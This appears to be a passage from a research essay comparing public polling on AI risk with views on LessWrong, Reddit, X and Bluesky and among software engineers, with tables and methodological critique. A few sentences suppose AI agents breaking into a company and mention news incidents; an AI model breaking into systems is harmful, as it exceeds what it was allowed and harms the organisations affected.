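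There's no sign that AI became a higher priority for the public during 2026, at least up to September in the United States and August in Britain. Most of the polls in the table give only one reading, so they can't show a trend.

### Britain: more worry, same priority

Britain is a good place to see the difference between worrying about AI and treating it as a priority, because it has a better series on general worry than the King's College London surveys. ONS (2026), a bulletin from Britain's Office for National Statistics, reports that 38% of adults thought in June 2026 that AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024. The agency draws its sample at random from people who have answered its earlier surveys, and 3,510 of them responded in June, so sampling error can't explain the 13-point rise since August 2024.

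The agency shows respondents a definition of AI before asking about it, and the definition changed between those dates. The newer version adds self-driving vehicles and says that AI can work independently, either of which might make it sound riskier. But the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them also rose, from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in June 2026, and the definition was the same both times. That share has nearly doubled from 14% in November 2023, while the share who expect to benefit has barely changed (38% then, 36% now). On balance, the increase came from people who previously had no view either way.

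British worry about AI has therefore clearly grown. Yet almost nobody names AI when asked what the country's problems are.

Employment might be an exception. ONS found that 54% of adults called it an important issue in June 2026, up from 31% two years earlier, and almost half of those aged 16 to 49 thought AI could put their job at risk. Some of the adults who chose employment may have had AI in mind, but others will have been thinking of an ordinary shortage of jobs, and ONS didn't ask which.

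American workers, too, are more worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. This supports Quinnipiac, which found a rise, over YouGov, whose series is flat. If Jain is right about what turns worry into a priority, workers' worry about their own jobs is the most important measure to track.

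### What people want done

CBS News concluded from its September 2026 poll with YouGov that Americans mostly want AI development to slow down, and very few want to stop it completely. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Most doubted that AI companies would manage it responsibly by themselves, but they thought companies and government should share the job.

In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI development was too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with around half of Republicans. Young adults were more worried about the pace than people over 60.

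Most people in the CBS News poll also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Somebody can consistently want both a slower pace and an American lead if she expects China to slow down as well or thinks America can give up some of its lead. But many respondents have probably never had to choose between the two. In the Associated Press poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, far fewer than wanted it to keep AI under human control. This suggests that people would choose control if the two conflicted, though neither poll made them choose.

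Jerusalem Demsas, editor of the magazine that commissioned Jain's poll, makes a similar point about remedies. Voters say they would support a universal basic income if AI caused the problems they fear, but she notes that they may be imagining $15,000 a year or $50,000. Support for slowing AI down could be just as vague, since both a two-month delay to the next chatbot and a ten-year international treaty would count.

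### From opinion to votes

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the midterms of 3 November 2026 said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. In the states CBS News examined, most voters in cities, suburbs and rural areas alike opposed new ones.

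This is the best evidence that anything connected with AI affects how people vote, but it's weaker than it first appears. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly Republican, so the issue can't have outweighed party for them. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but Democrats were already more worried about AI, so many of these voters would have chosen the same candidate anyway. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and won, but we would need to compare them with similar candidates who ignored the issue to know whether it helped them.

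People can also oppose a data centre without fearing AI. CBS News polling earlier in the year found that people worried about the environment and local resources, though more thought data centres were good for local tax revenue than bad for it. The two attitudes are still related, since voters who thought AI would help society were more open to having a data centre nearby.

Voters who want slower AI have no obvious party to vote for. The Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle AI, and that only around half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party would handle it better. Two-thirds disapprove of how President Trump has handled AI. That disapproval could strongly influence elections if one party earned people's trust on the issue, but it could also remain just one of voters' many complaints.

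Donations, protests and letters to legislators would be a better test of strong feeling, because each takes money or time. But they're hard to study with a national poll, which would probably include too few people who had done any of them to compare from year to year. If just one adult in a hundred wrote to a legislator about AI, that would be more than two and a half million Americans, enough to send every congressional office thousands of letters. So action could grow a great deal, and matter politically, without visibly changing any of the percentages above. Testing Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' view that warnings of extinction haven't produced a sustained movement would require counts of events, members and money rather than more opinion polls.

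### The warnings of September 2026

Public warnings by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 offer a rough before-and-after test. If alarm depends heavily on the news, it should have risen that month.

Worry barely changed on the questions asked both shortly before the calls for a slower pace and again in September. The share who thought AI's impact on society was negative rose 3 points in Reuters/Ipsos polling, which is within sampling error, and Quinnipiac's figure was 2 points lower than in March. The category closest to AI in Gallup's list of problems stayed at 1%. Gallup began its September interviews on the 1st, before the calls, so that reading can't capture their full effect. Its July round ran from 1 to 19 July (Gallup, 2026), and if the September round lasted as long, it mixes answers from before and after the calls.

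These comparisons can't rule out that the warnings had an effect. The margin of error for comparing the August and September polls is 3.8 points. If the warnings changed minds only among the 69% of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the calls, they would have had to turn between 5 and 6 of every hundred of those people against AI to move the national figure that much. A smaller effect could go undetected.

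The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere had been in the news since July, so the "before" readings in August already included any alarm those stories had caused. There is also no way to tell how opinion would have changed without the warnings, because there is no comparable country that didn't hear them. The warnings might have increased worry while the war with Iran and an approaching election drew people's attention away from AI.

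That last problem is worst for questions about priorities, since an issue can lose its place just because another rises. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who see inflation as a big issue rose by 7 points between October and November. The share for immigration fell by 3 points in the same month, though people may have been no happier about it. ONS (2026) found no sign of new alarm about jobs after the warnings either. Employment was an important issue for 51% of British adults between 7 October and 1 November, slightly fewer than in June.

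The American series end in September, too early to show whether any effect had faded by November. The warnings of 2023 provide a longer test. That year's jump in Pew's measure of general worry has lasted, whereas fear of extinction in YouGov's polls had faded by the end of 2024 but later recovered. General worry seems to last longer than fear of catastrophe. But AI has hardly been out of the news since 2023, so nobody has yet seen whether general worry lasts once the coverage stops.

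### Experiments with warnings

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who sees a warning, as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their title is a reply to the common criticism that people who warn about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases.

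Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

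This is good evidence that warnings can cause alarm, meaning that people expect or fear catastrophe. It also indicates that people can grow more worried about several of AI's dangers at once, rather than dividing a fixed amount of worry among them. AI does compete with concerns such as rent and health care when people are asked about their priorities, because they can name only one or two.

The experiments don't show that warnings make AI a priority. Researchers showed participants the headlines and questioned them soon afterwards, whereas a person at home may scroll past the same headline, or read a reassuring one an hour later and forget both by the weekend. Concern is also different from support for a policy. In YouGov's randomised test of 2023, support for a pause in AI development was hardly higher among people who saw the technology leaders' warning.

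A forum may have a larger effect than one headline because its members keep coming back. But each message could have a smaller effect if the hundredth warning adds little to the first ninety-nine. An experiment that paid people to read an AI forum for a month, and surveyed them again six months later, would help settle this.

### Whether online alarm reaches the public through the news

If headlines can make people more afraid, forums might influence people who never visit them. Forum members develop arguments together, and some of them are researchers, or later write books or advise politicians. A reporter eventually quotes one of them, and the audience hears the argument without being told it came from a forum. The book behind the Harvard event followed part of this route, since Nate Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded LessWrong.

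On this view, a forum full of alarmed people does not represent the public today, but it can be an early sign of what the public will think later. It can also help public alarm to grow.

Alarm on forums could be an early sign of public alarm without causing it. When AI agents break into a company, forum members discuss it the same evening, the public hears about it over the following days, and pollsters publish their results weeks later. The break-in causes both the forum's alarm and the public's. News coverage can also influence forums, because much forum discussion starts with a link to a news story.

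The events of 2023 are consistent with the argument but don't confirm it, because an idea that had long circulated on specialist forums became front-page news just as millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time.

On the whole, the public's fears about AI don't resemble the forums' fears, which suggests that forums aren't the main source of public alarm. When ONS asked British adults how AI could harm them personally, 81% chose difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of their data without consent and 63% cybercrime. In America the most visible political fight has been over data centres. People can learn about all of these from their phones, their bills and their local council, without a forum. Forums are a more plausible source of the fear of extinction, which nobody can get from personal experience, though the idea could also have come from a film or a news report.

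## How views on AI forums compare with those of the public

Some AI communities are gloomy about AI and others are delighted by it, so how strongly a forum is selected for alarm has to be measured forum by forum. LessWrong members have estimated the probability of a global catastrophe in surveys, so alarm there can mean expecting catastrophe. On Reddit, X and Bluesky, researchers have mostly measured the tone of posts, which is closer to measuring general worry.

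### LessWrong

LessWrong's unofficial community survey for 2024 had 279 respondents. Their median age was 31, 92% were male at birth, about half lived in the United States, and 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Fifty-nine percent used chatbots or similar tools at least daily.

In the survey, 236 people estimated the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out more than 90% of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 30%, but a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said 65% or more. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, American adults gave a median estimate of 15% for extinction from AI by 2100.

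LessWrong users look twice as alarmed as the public, but the question they were asked also covers nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 results give a separate figure for AI. If a typical respondent attributed half of the danger to AI, LessWrong's median for AI would be about 15%, the same as the public's. Respondents probably attribute more than half to AI, given how much they write about it, but that is a guess.

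The public's figure is also unreliable. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but 750,000 times lower, or roughly one in 15 million, when it asked for odds. People who rarely think in probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "hardly any chance". If many people in Rethink Priorities' poll did this, the gap between LessWrong and the public is wider than the figures of 30% and 15% suggest.

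LessWrong's members may or may not think an AI disaster is much likelier than other people do, but they certainly give the subject far more attention. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and another 29% answered "sorta". About 1% of Americans name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. These are very different questions, but more similar ones would probably still show a gap.

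### Who answers the forums' surveys

Nobody can calculate a response rate for LessWrong's survey, because it is open to anyone who sees the link and there is no count of how many people do. The number of respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024, partly because the organiser promoted the latest survey less. The site gets about 1.7 million visits a month, so even if most are repeat visits, only a tiny share of its readers respond. Among respondents, 88% answered the catastrophe question in 2023 and 85% did in 2024.

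People who answer the LessWrong survey are unusually engaged. In 2024, 27% had written a post that was selected for the front page, a share the survey's organiser considered far too high to be true of the forum's users in general. Only a third had never written a post or comment, though on most sites such readers greatly outnumber everyone else. Of all respondents, 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the long series of essays on which the forum was built.

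The company AE Studio surveyed about 375 alignment researchers and effective altruists, but it isn't clear whether the results overstate alarm. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic argued that highly engaged effective altruists favour long-term causes, such as preventing extinction, while less engaged ones favour more immediate causes. AE Studio replied that its results didn't support this, because almost everyone in its sample was highly engaged. It added that members' guesses about the community's views matched the critic's older data better than their own answers did. If that is right, members can misjudge their community's views.

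The Effective Altruism Forum, where members of that movement discuss AI along with subjects such as global poverty, also surveys its users every year. The Centre for Effective Altruism uses the results to plan the forum's strategy. Its *Take the 2025 EA Forum user survey* (2025) made every question optional and gave a much shorter version to people who hadn't used the forum for a year. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how likely the forum's ordinary members think an AI catastrophe is.

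The nearest substitute is a February 2026 survey of people who attended a gathering of AI safety leaders, 59 of whom let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. One critic on the forum objected that organisers invite people partly because they agree, have them read memos by central figures in the movement, poll them, and then announce that the leading thinkers agree. He estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about the subject.

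| Group | Date | Event by 2100, unless stated | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong survey respondents | 2024 | More than 90% of humanity dies, from any cause | 30% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |
| American adults (Rethink Priorities) | 2023 | Extinction from AI | 15% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no fixed date | 5% |

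The safety leaders' estimate is no higher than LessWrong's, even though they work on AI risk and their question also included disempowerment, which people could survive. Differences in wording may explain this, but the comparison does not support the idea that the people closest to the centre of the movement are the most frightened.

### Reddit's AI communities

Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, analysed 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, the separate communities that make up Reddit. People wrote the comments between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. The researchers had ChatGPT label each comment positive, neutral or negative. In the ten subreddits with the most comments, the prevailing tone varied widely:

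| Subreddit | Comments | Comments per author | More common tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2.5 | Positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1.3 | Negative |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 1,761 | 2.1 | Positive |
| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1.5 | Negative |
| r/artificial | 1,259 | 1.7 | Negative |
| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 4.9 | Negative |
| r/OpenAI | 1,177 | 1.6 | Positive |
| r/wallstreetbets | 1,087 | 1.5 | Positive |
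| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 1.4 | Positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 2.4 | Negative |

Qi and colleagues conclude that people generally see AI as beneficial, but they don't give an overall share of positive comments. The five positive communities supplied 62% of the comments in the table, and more than half of those came from r/singularity alone. Without r/singularity, 59% of the comments would come from the negative communities. Whether Reddit appears positive about AI therefore depends heavily on how much weight is given to r/singularity, a large community of enthusiasts.

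Some of these communities probably attract people who are enthusiastic about AI. In the summer of 2023, only 10% of Americans told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI, so a subreddit where positive comments outnumber negative ones seems unusually positive compared with the public. People who join r/ChatGPT mostly want to use ChatGPT. By contrast, r/slatestarcodex, where comments lean negative, is for readers of a blog that shares much of its audience with LessWrong.

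The researchers also counted emotional words to compare seven subreddits about technology with the other three. Comments in the technology group used more words for both positive and negative emotions, which Qi and colleagues interpret as greater polarisation. But the differences are tiny. For negative emotions, the gap was 0.10 percentage points, or about one extra word in a thousand.

The largest topic was AI's consciousness and intelligence, with 1,488 comments, while AI and jobs had 581. Extinction wasn't among the ten largest topics, but those ten covered only 29% of the comments, so people could have discussed extinction a good deal without the method identifying it as a major topic.

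### How keywords select for alarm

Most text analyses begin with a keyword search, and the choice of keywords can determine the result. Qi and colleagues searched for fairly neutral terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "artificial intelligence". A search for "AI safety" would have found a much higher share of worried people, because few others use the phrase.

Searching a forum for "AI safety" can overstate how much of its discussion of AI is alarmed. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about AI, and 100 of them express alarm. If 40 of those 100 and 20 of the other posts contain "AI safety", the search returns 60 posts, and two-thirds of them express alarm, compared with 10% of all the posts about AI. The search also misses a post from a nurse who writes that the new chatbot at work frightens her, because she has no reason to call that AI safety.

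Keywords can create false trends too. If companies started putting "AI safety" in every product announcement, the posts a search finds would become calmer on average even if nobody's opinion had changed. Newspapers could make those posts more alarmed by teaching frightened readers the phrase. An analyst can check for this by drawing a random sample of all the forum's posts at each date and counting how many relevant ones the keywords missed.

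### X, Bluesky and Hacker News

An exploratory analysis of X covered around 400,000 posts from about 740 influential accounts that discuss AI. The sample began with about 50 hand-picked accounts, added others according to who followed whom, and left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. An AI model then sorted the accounts into five camps. One camp expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, and another considers the risk catastrophic but manageable. A third wants to build more powerful AI quickly, a fourth wants to make it open to everyone, and the fifth doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence.

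This shows that prominent people on X disagree strongly about AI, but not how common each view is. Starting from 50 different accounts might also have produced a different mix of camps. The results are weak evidence about ordinary users, who could be more or less alarmed than the prominent ones.

Bluesky provides better evidence of a gap, though the analysis is rough. It used GPT-5 to extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts each on Bluesky, whose users lean left, and Truth Social, whose users lean right. The write-up describes 64% of Bluesky's claims as "very negative", but a reader pointed out that the chart seemed to label them only "somewhat negative". Even a search by hand found hardly any Bluesky posts that clearly treated AI as a force for good.

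Bluesky leans left, so the fairest comparison is with left-leaning Americans rather than the whole country. In Rutgers' August 2026 survey, 44% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. If Bluesky's users shared that confidence and were equally willing to write about it, favourable posts would be easy to find. So Bluesky's posts are probably much more hostile to AI than its users' politics would predict, though that hostility isn't necessarily fear of catastrophe.

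No comparable survey or text analysis seems to exist for Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so it is not known how its users' views compare with the public's.

### What has changed over time

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They paid three people to read each of more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots and mark any hopes and concerns. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI has more than tripled since the 1980s, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

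The tripling is based on few examples. Readers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers marked it as mentioning the concern. They had tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, where about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were mistakes. Requiring two readers to agree removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the real cases. A constant error rate wouldn't create a trend, but with so few mentions, a handful of errors could noticeably change the figure for a single year.

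Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper by training a program on the Times paragraphs and running it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Concern about loss of control became more common there too. This is evidence that the rise wasn't peculiar to either place, since a newspaper and a forum select what appears in them in very different ways. But the two trends aren't independent, because Redditors read newspapers, and both they and Times writers heard the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

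Researchers looked for a change in the type of danger people discussed on LessWrong. They collected 884 posts tagged as AI risk or alignment from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. A program classified each post as being about abstract risks, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal, or tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malicious software. It compared the post with 32 example sentences for each type and chose the closer type. Its labels matched the researchers' on 85% of 40 test posts.

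The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT's release. That moved the forum a little closer to the public, which worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. But most posts were still about abstract risks, and the study did not measure whether posters had become more afraid. Someone might turn from theoretical arguments to present dangers because the theory now seems less convincing or because the danger seems closer. The tags also excluded posts about AI that did not discuss its risks.

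Respondents to LessWrong's surveys probably didn't become more alarmed between 2023 and 2024. The median answer to the catastrophe question dropped from 65% to 30%, apparently because the 2023 version asked for the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe. One respondent complained that the question contained two negatives, and the 2024 results label it "fixed". Reversing the 2023 answers gives a median chance of catastrophe of 35% and a mean of 42.4%, compared with a mean of 38.7% in 2024. Chance could explain a difference of up to about 5 points between the means. The median date respondents gave for the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology transforms the world beyond prediction, was 2040 in both surveys. The share of people who were concerned in Pew's surveys was flat over roughly the same period.

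### Did the members change, or did new ones arrive?

The share of a forum's authors who are alarmed can really rise even if nobody becomes more alarmed. A hypothetical forum has 200 authors, 40% of them alarmed. Over the next year, half of the alarmed authors and half of the others leave, and 200 newcomers arrive. Alarm among the 100 who stay rises to 45%, and 60% of the newcomers are alarmed. The forum now has 165 alarmed authors out of 300, or 55%. Changed minds account for less than 2 points of the 15-point rise, and the newcomers account for more than 13.

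LessWrong has a lot of turnover. *2022 Survey Results* notes that the average age of respondents stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014 and was only 28 in 2016, which couldn't have happened if the same people had kept answering. By 2024 it was 32, a rise of only four years in eight. More than half of the 2024 respondents had joined the community within the previous five years, and about a tenth within the previous year.

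None of these studies shows whether forum members changed their minds or the membership itself changed. Fast and Horvitz count Reddit posts without following their authors. The researchers who studied LessWrong's posts argue that the shift to tangible risks was a collective one, because up to 94% of authors had written about both types. But that doesn't show that anyone changed focus, since an author who wrote about both might have joined after ChatGPT's release. The figure also can't describe all 454 authors in the original collection unless many posts had several authors. At most 349 posts were about tangible risks, so with one author per post, fewer than eight in ten authors could have written one. The 94% may cover only a more active subset. Among posts that clearly belonged to one type, 2.3% of authors had written both.

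LessWrong may already have the data to answer the question. Its survey includes an optional key that lets the organiser match a person's answers across years, and 140 of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier survey. Even if only half of them used the key, comparing their answers would show whether individual members had become more worried, though it wouldn't cover people who had left. An analyst could also compare posts by authors who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release with posts by those active in only one period.

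### Why tone and poll answers differ

Polls count people who all answered the same question, whereas text analyses count posts on whatever topics the writers chose. Weighting each writer equally would stop prolific posters from dominating the result, but it would still leave out the opinions of people who read without posting.

Negative comments also include complaints that don't express alarm. Qi and colleagues quote one that says GPT-4 doesn't understand anything and that AI is just a marketing buzzword. Its writer is unimpressed by GPT-4 and presumably not very worried that it is dangerous. Someone who is frightened of AI can also write calmly about a new safety technique, and a program might label that comment neutral or even positive.

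Programs that classify posts make mistakes that distort both the measured level of alarm and its trend. Suppose a program recognises 80% of alarmed posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10% of posts are alarmed, it will flag 17%. If the true share doubles to 20%, it will flag 24%, so it overstates alarm at both dates but understates the increase. Sarcasm is especially hard to classify. In the comparison of Bluesky with Truth Social, GPT-5 sometimes interpreted jokes as meaning the opposite of what their writers intended.

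A forum post shows that its author cared enough to write it, which a poll answer doesn't. Having both posts and poll answers from the same people would be more informative than having either alone.

### A survey that would measure the gap

A better test would ask a forum's posters, its silent readers and a random sample of the public the same question in the same week. Pew's question on excitement and concern would measure general worry, and YouGov's question on AI ending the human race would measure fear of catastrophe. All three groups should answer online, with the same options in the same order. If they answered in different weeks, an event such as a break-in by AI agents could frighten one group after the others had answered.

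Surveying a forum's silent readers as well as its posters would require the operator's help. The operator could draw a random sample of accounts that had logged in during the past month and separate recent posters from the rest. To reach readers without accounts, it could show an invitation on a random selection of visits. Daily visitors would be far more likely to see the invitation than monthly visitors, so the researchers would have to ask people how often they visit and give frequent visitors' answers less weight.

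The invitation could describe a short survey about public issues, with a few questions on subjects other than AI, so that it doesn't attract mainly people who worry about AI. Paying everyone for their time would also help. The researchers should publish the response rate for each group, which LessWrong's open survey can't provide.

With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 4.4 points before weighting. Suppose 20% of the public, 45% of silent readers and 60% of posters were very concerned. The 25-point gap between the public and silent readers would show how unusual the forum's audience is, and the 15-point gap between silent readers and posters would show how much more alarmed posters are. Weighting posters by how much they write would bring the estimate closer to what a visitor sees.

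LessWrong's readers would probably be much younger and more often male than the random sample, so the researchers should also compare them with members of the public of the same age, sex and education. If most of the gap in views disappeared, it would mainly reflect the forum's demographics rather than a special appeal to people alarmed about AI. The unadjusted gap would still be the right measure of how badly the forum represents the public.

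With permission, the researchers could link posters' answers to their recent posts and test how well tone predicts opinion. Re-interviewing everyone a year later, including people who had left the forum, would show who had changed their mind. A new random sample of members would show how newcomers differed. One forum would be enough to start, and LessWrong would be an obvious candidate because it already surveys its members. A second study on r/ChatGPT would be just as valuable, because the gap there might be reversed.

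## Engineers who use AI and people outside the technology sector

More than half of the people who answered LessWrong's 2024 survey worked or studied in computing. A forum like this could therefore seem alarmed about AI because it attracts engineers, even if none of them joined because they were worried. This explanation holds only if engineers worry about AI more than other people do.

In this section, "alarm" means fear of catastrophe where a survey asked about it. Most surveys of engineers asked instead about attitudes to AI tools, which are at best a rough guide to general worry.

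### Two views of people who work with AI

Paul Graham has remarked that people who understand AI well worry about it more. The argument for this is that engineers see AI improve before the public does. An engineer can give a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself) a task it failed at in the spring and see how much it has improved, while a bus driver hears about the improvement months later, if at all. On this view, the public will become alarmed too as it learns what engineers already know.

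People who hold the opposite view point out that technology workers benefit from AI. Many are paid to build or sell it, some own shares in companies that profit from it, and writing code is one of the things it does best. The harms fall more heavily on illustrators, translators and people who live near data centres, so one should expect to find the alarm among them.

Engineers' accounts of coding agents don't clearly favour either view. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes Marc Backes, a senior software engineer who now uses agents for work he used to enjoy doing himself. He finds this "definitely less fulfilling" and fears being left behind. Simon Willison, who founded an open-source software project, finds his job a lot more fulfilling because he can finish projects alone that once needed a small team, though he says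 keeping up with new tools is tiring. The venture capitalist Deedy Das describes anxiety among tech workers as "off the charts", and a psychotherapist in the San Francisco Bay Area says her clients no longer know who they are if software can do their work.

Therapists mostly see distressed people, and journalists look for people with something striking to say, so these accounts can't show how common either reaction is. They are also all about work. Nobody in the article mentions the main fear on LessWrong, that AI might escape human control or kill people.

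### Four groups and three worries

"People in tech" can mean engineers who use AI or at least three other groups, and a survey of one group is weak evidence about the others. People who have worked in the technology industry are a broader group that includes a phone company's retired receptionist but may leave out a programmer who has spent her career at a hospital. AI researchers study and develop the methods behind AI systems, and most don't work for the few leading laboratories. Employees of those laboratories include lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers.

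Engineers have at least three worries about AI: that its code is unreliable, that it will take their jobs, and that people will lose control of it. The first tends to weaken the other two. Suppose Priya's coding agent keeps calling functions that don't exist. She has good reason to distrust its code, but little reason to think it will replace her or escape human control. If next year's agent makes no mistakes, her distrust will fade and she may start to worry about her job. A headline about programmers losing trust in AI could therefore mean that they have become less alarmed about what it might do.

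### The nearest direct comparison

The best available comparison between technology workers and the public is from a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult American citizens, conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026. Respondents said whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and results are reported separately for those who had ever worked in the technology industry. The last two rows below are calculated from the first two.

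| Answer | Ever worked in technology | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned | 43% | 41% |
| Not very or not at all concerned | 51% | 45% |
| No opinion either way | 6% | 14% |
| Concerned, among those with an opinion | 46% | 48% |

Technology workers were 2 points more likely than the public to be concerned and 6 points more likely not to be, as fewer of them were undecided. Among people with an opinion, technology workers were slightly less concerned than the public, so the direction of the difference depends on whether the undecided are counted.

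YouGov doesn't say how many respondents had worked in technology. If there were 300, the 43% figure for that group would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. A 20-point gap between technology workers and the public would almost certainly have shown up, but a 5-point gap in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

"A technology" could also mean nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so some of the 43% may not have been thinking of AI. The group is defined by industry, so it includes phone company receptionists as well as programmers. Engineers who use AI could be much more or much less worried than the receptionists, and the average would not show the difference.

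The same survey partly supports the first step in Graham's argument. Among people who had worked in technology, 74% thought a technology was already more intelligent than people (20%) or was likely to be eventually (54%), compared with 65% of all adults. With 300 technology workers in the sample, the 9-point gap is probably real. Technology workers seem to expect more of machines, but they aren't noticeably more afraid of extinction. They were less worried about some everyday harms, such as the effect of technology on attention spans (64%, compared with 72% of people who had never worked in the industry).

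These figures suggest that attracting technology workers wouldn't be enough to fill a forum with alarmed people. Technology workers' odds of being concerned about extinction were 43 to 57, compared with 41 to 59 for all adults, which is a joining ratio of about 1.1. At the Harvard book event, the audience's odds of calling extinction from AI a global priority were several times those of other groups, so something more specific than occupation drew that audience.

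### What engineers think of their tools

The largest surveys of engineers have much bigger samples than YouGov's, but their questions are about tools at work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed its users every year since 2011 and has included questions about AI since 2023. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share using AI tools from 2023 to 2025, and Tech.co's *Survey* gives the shares who viewed the tools favourably and who trusted their accuracy. Stack Overflow (2026) has the latest favourability figure. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* gives the final figure for use, reporting that 17.2% of developers use no AI tools.

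| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable towards them | Trust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | 83% (new question) | 62% | New question |

Between 2023 and 2025, developers' use of AI nearly doubled while favourable views of it fell by 17 points. The complaints in Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) were mostly about quality, so the fall may not reflect growing alarm. Two-thirds of respondents said they were frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Respondents ranked ethical concerns seventh among nine reasons for rejecting any technology, not just AI.

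Some of the fall could also come from a change in who answered. Suppose a survey question goes only to people who use AI tools or plan to, and the next year it goes to everyone. The favourable share will drop even if nobody has changed their mind, because people who avoid AI tend to dislike it. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, so an analyst could check this by comparing only AI users across the years.

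In 2026, engineers' opinion of AI tools held steady or improved slightly, while Gallup and Quinnipiac found the American public becoming more negative than the year before. Favourable views among engineers rose by 2 points and unfavourable ones by 1, from 20.4% to 21.5%. The strongest positive answer gained 9 points, but this may not mean much, because the second answer changed from "favorable" in 2025 to "somewhat favorable" in 2026, which gave engineers without reservations a reason to move up to "very favorable". If engineers' worries were an early sign of the public's, one might have expected them to rise at least as fast.

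Stack Overflow's most dramatic claim is that trust in AI's output leapt from 31% to more than 87% in one year. The two figures come from different questions. In 2025 respondents rated AI's accuracy on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 they chose among statements, and the most popular, with 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". An engineer who checks every line because he distrusts AI could honestly choose that statement, and Stack Overflow would count him as trusting it. (Published versions of the 2025 figure itself range from 29% to 33%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) has trust falling from 40% to 29%, about the same drop as in the table.)

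Engineers' trust in AI has narrow limits. Only 6.6% said they trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, but only 20% use it to deploy or run the live systems that customers depend on. This is a worry about control of a sort, but it is ordinary caution about trusting something unproven with important work, and it doesn't require believing that AI has hostile intentions.

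Experience seems to make engineers less impressed by AI. In 2025 the most experienced developers were the least likely to trust AI highly and the most likely to distrust it highly. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports a similar finding by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Of developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least sixteen years. If understanding software made people worry about AI's power, we would expect veterans to be more impressed by it than beginners. This isn't quite a test of Graham's remark, because a veteran programmer may know little about how AI systems work, and AI can more easily improve on a beginner's code.

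### Who answers developer surveys

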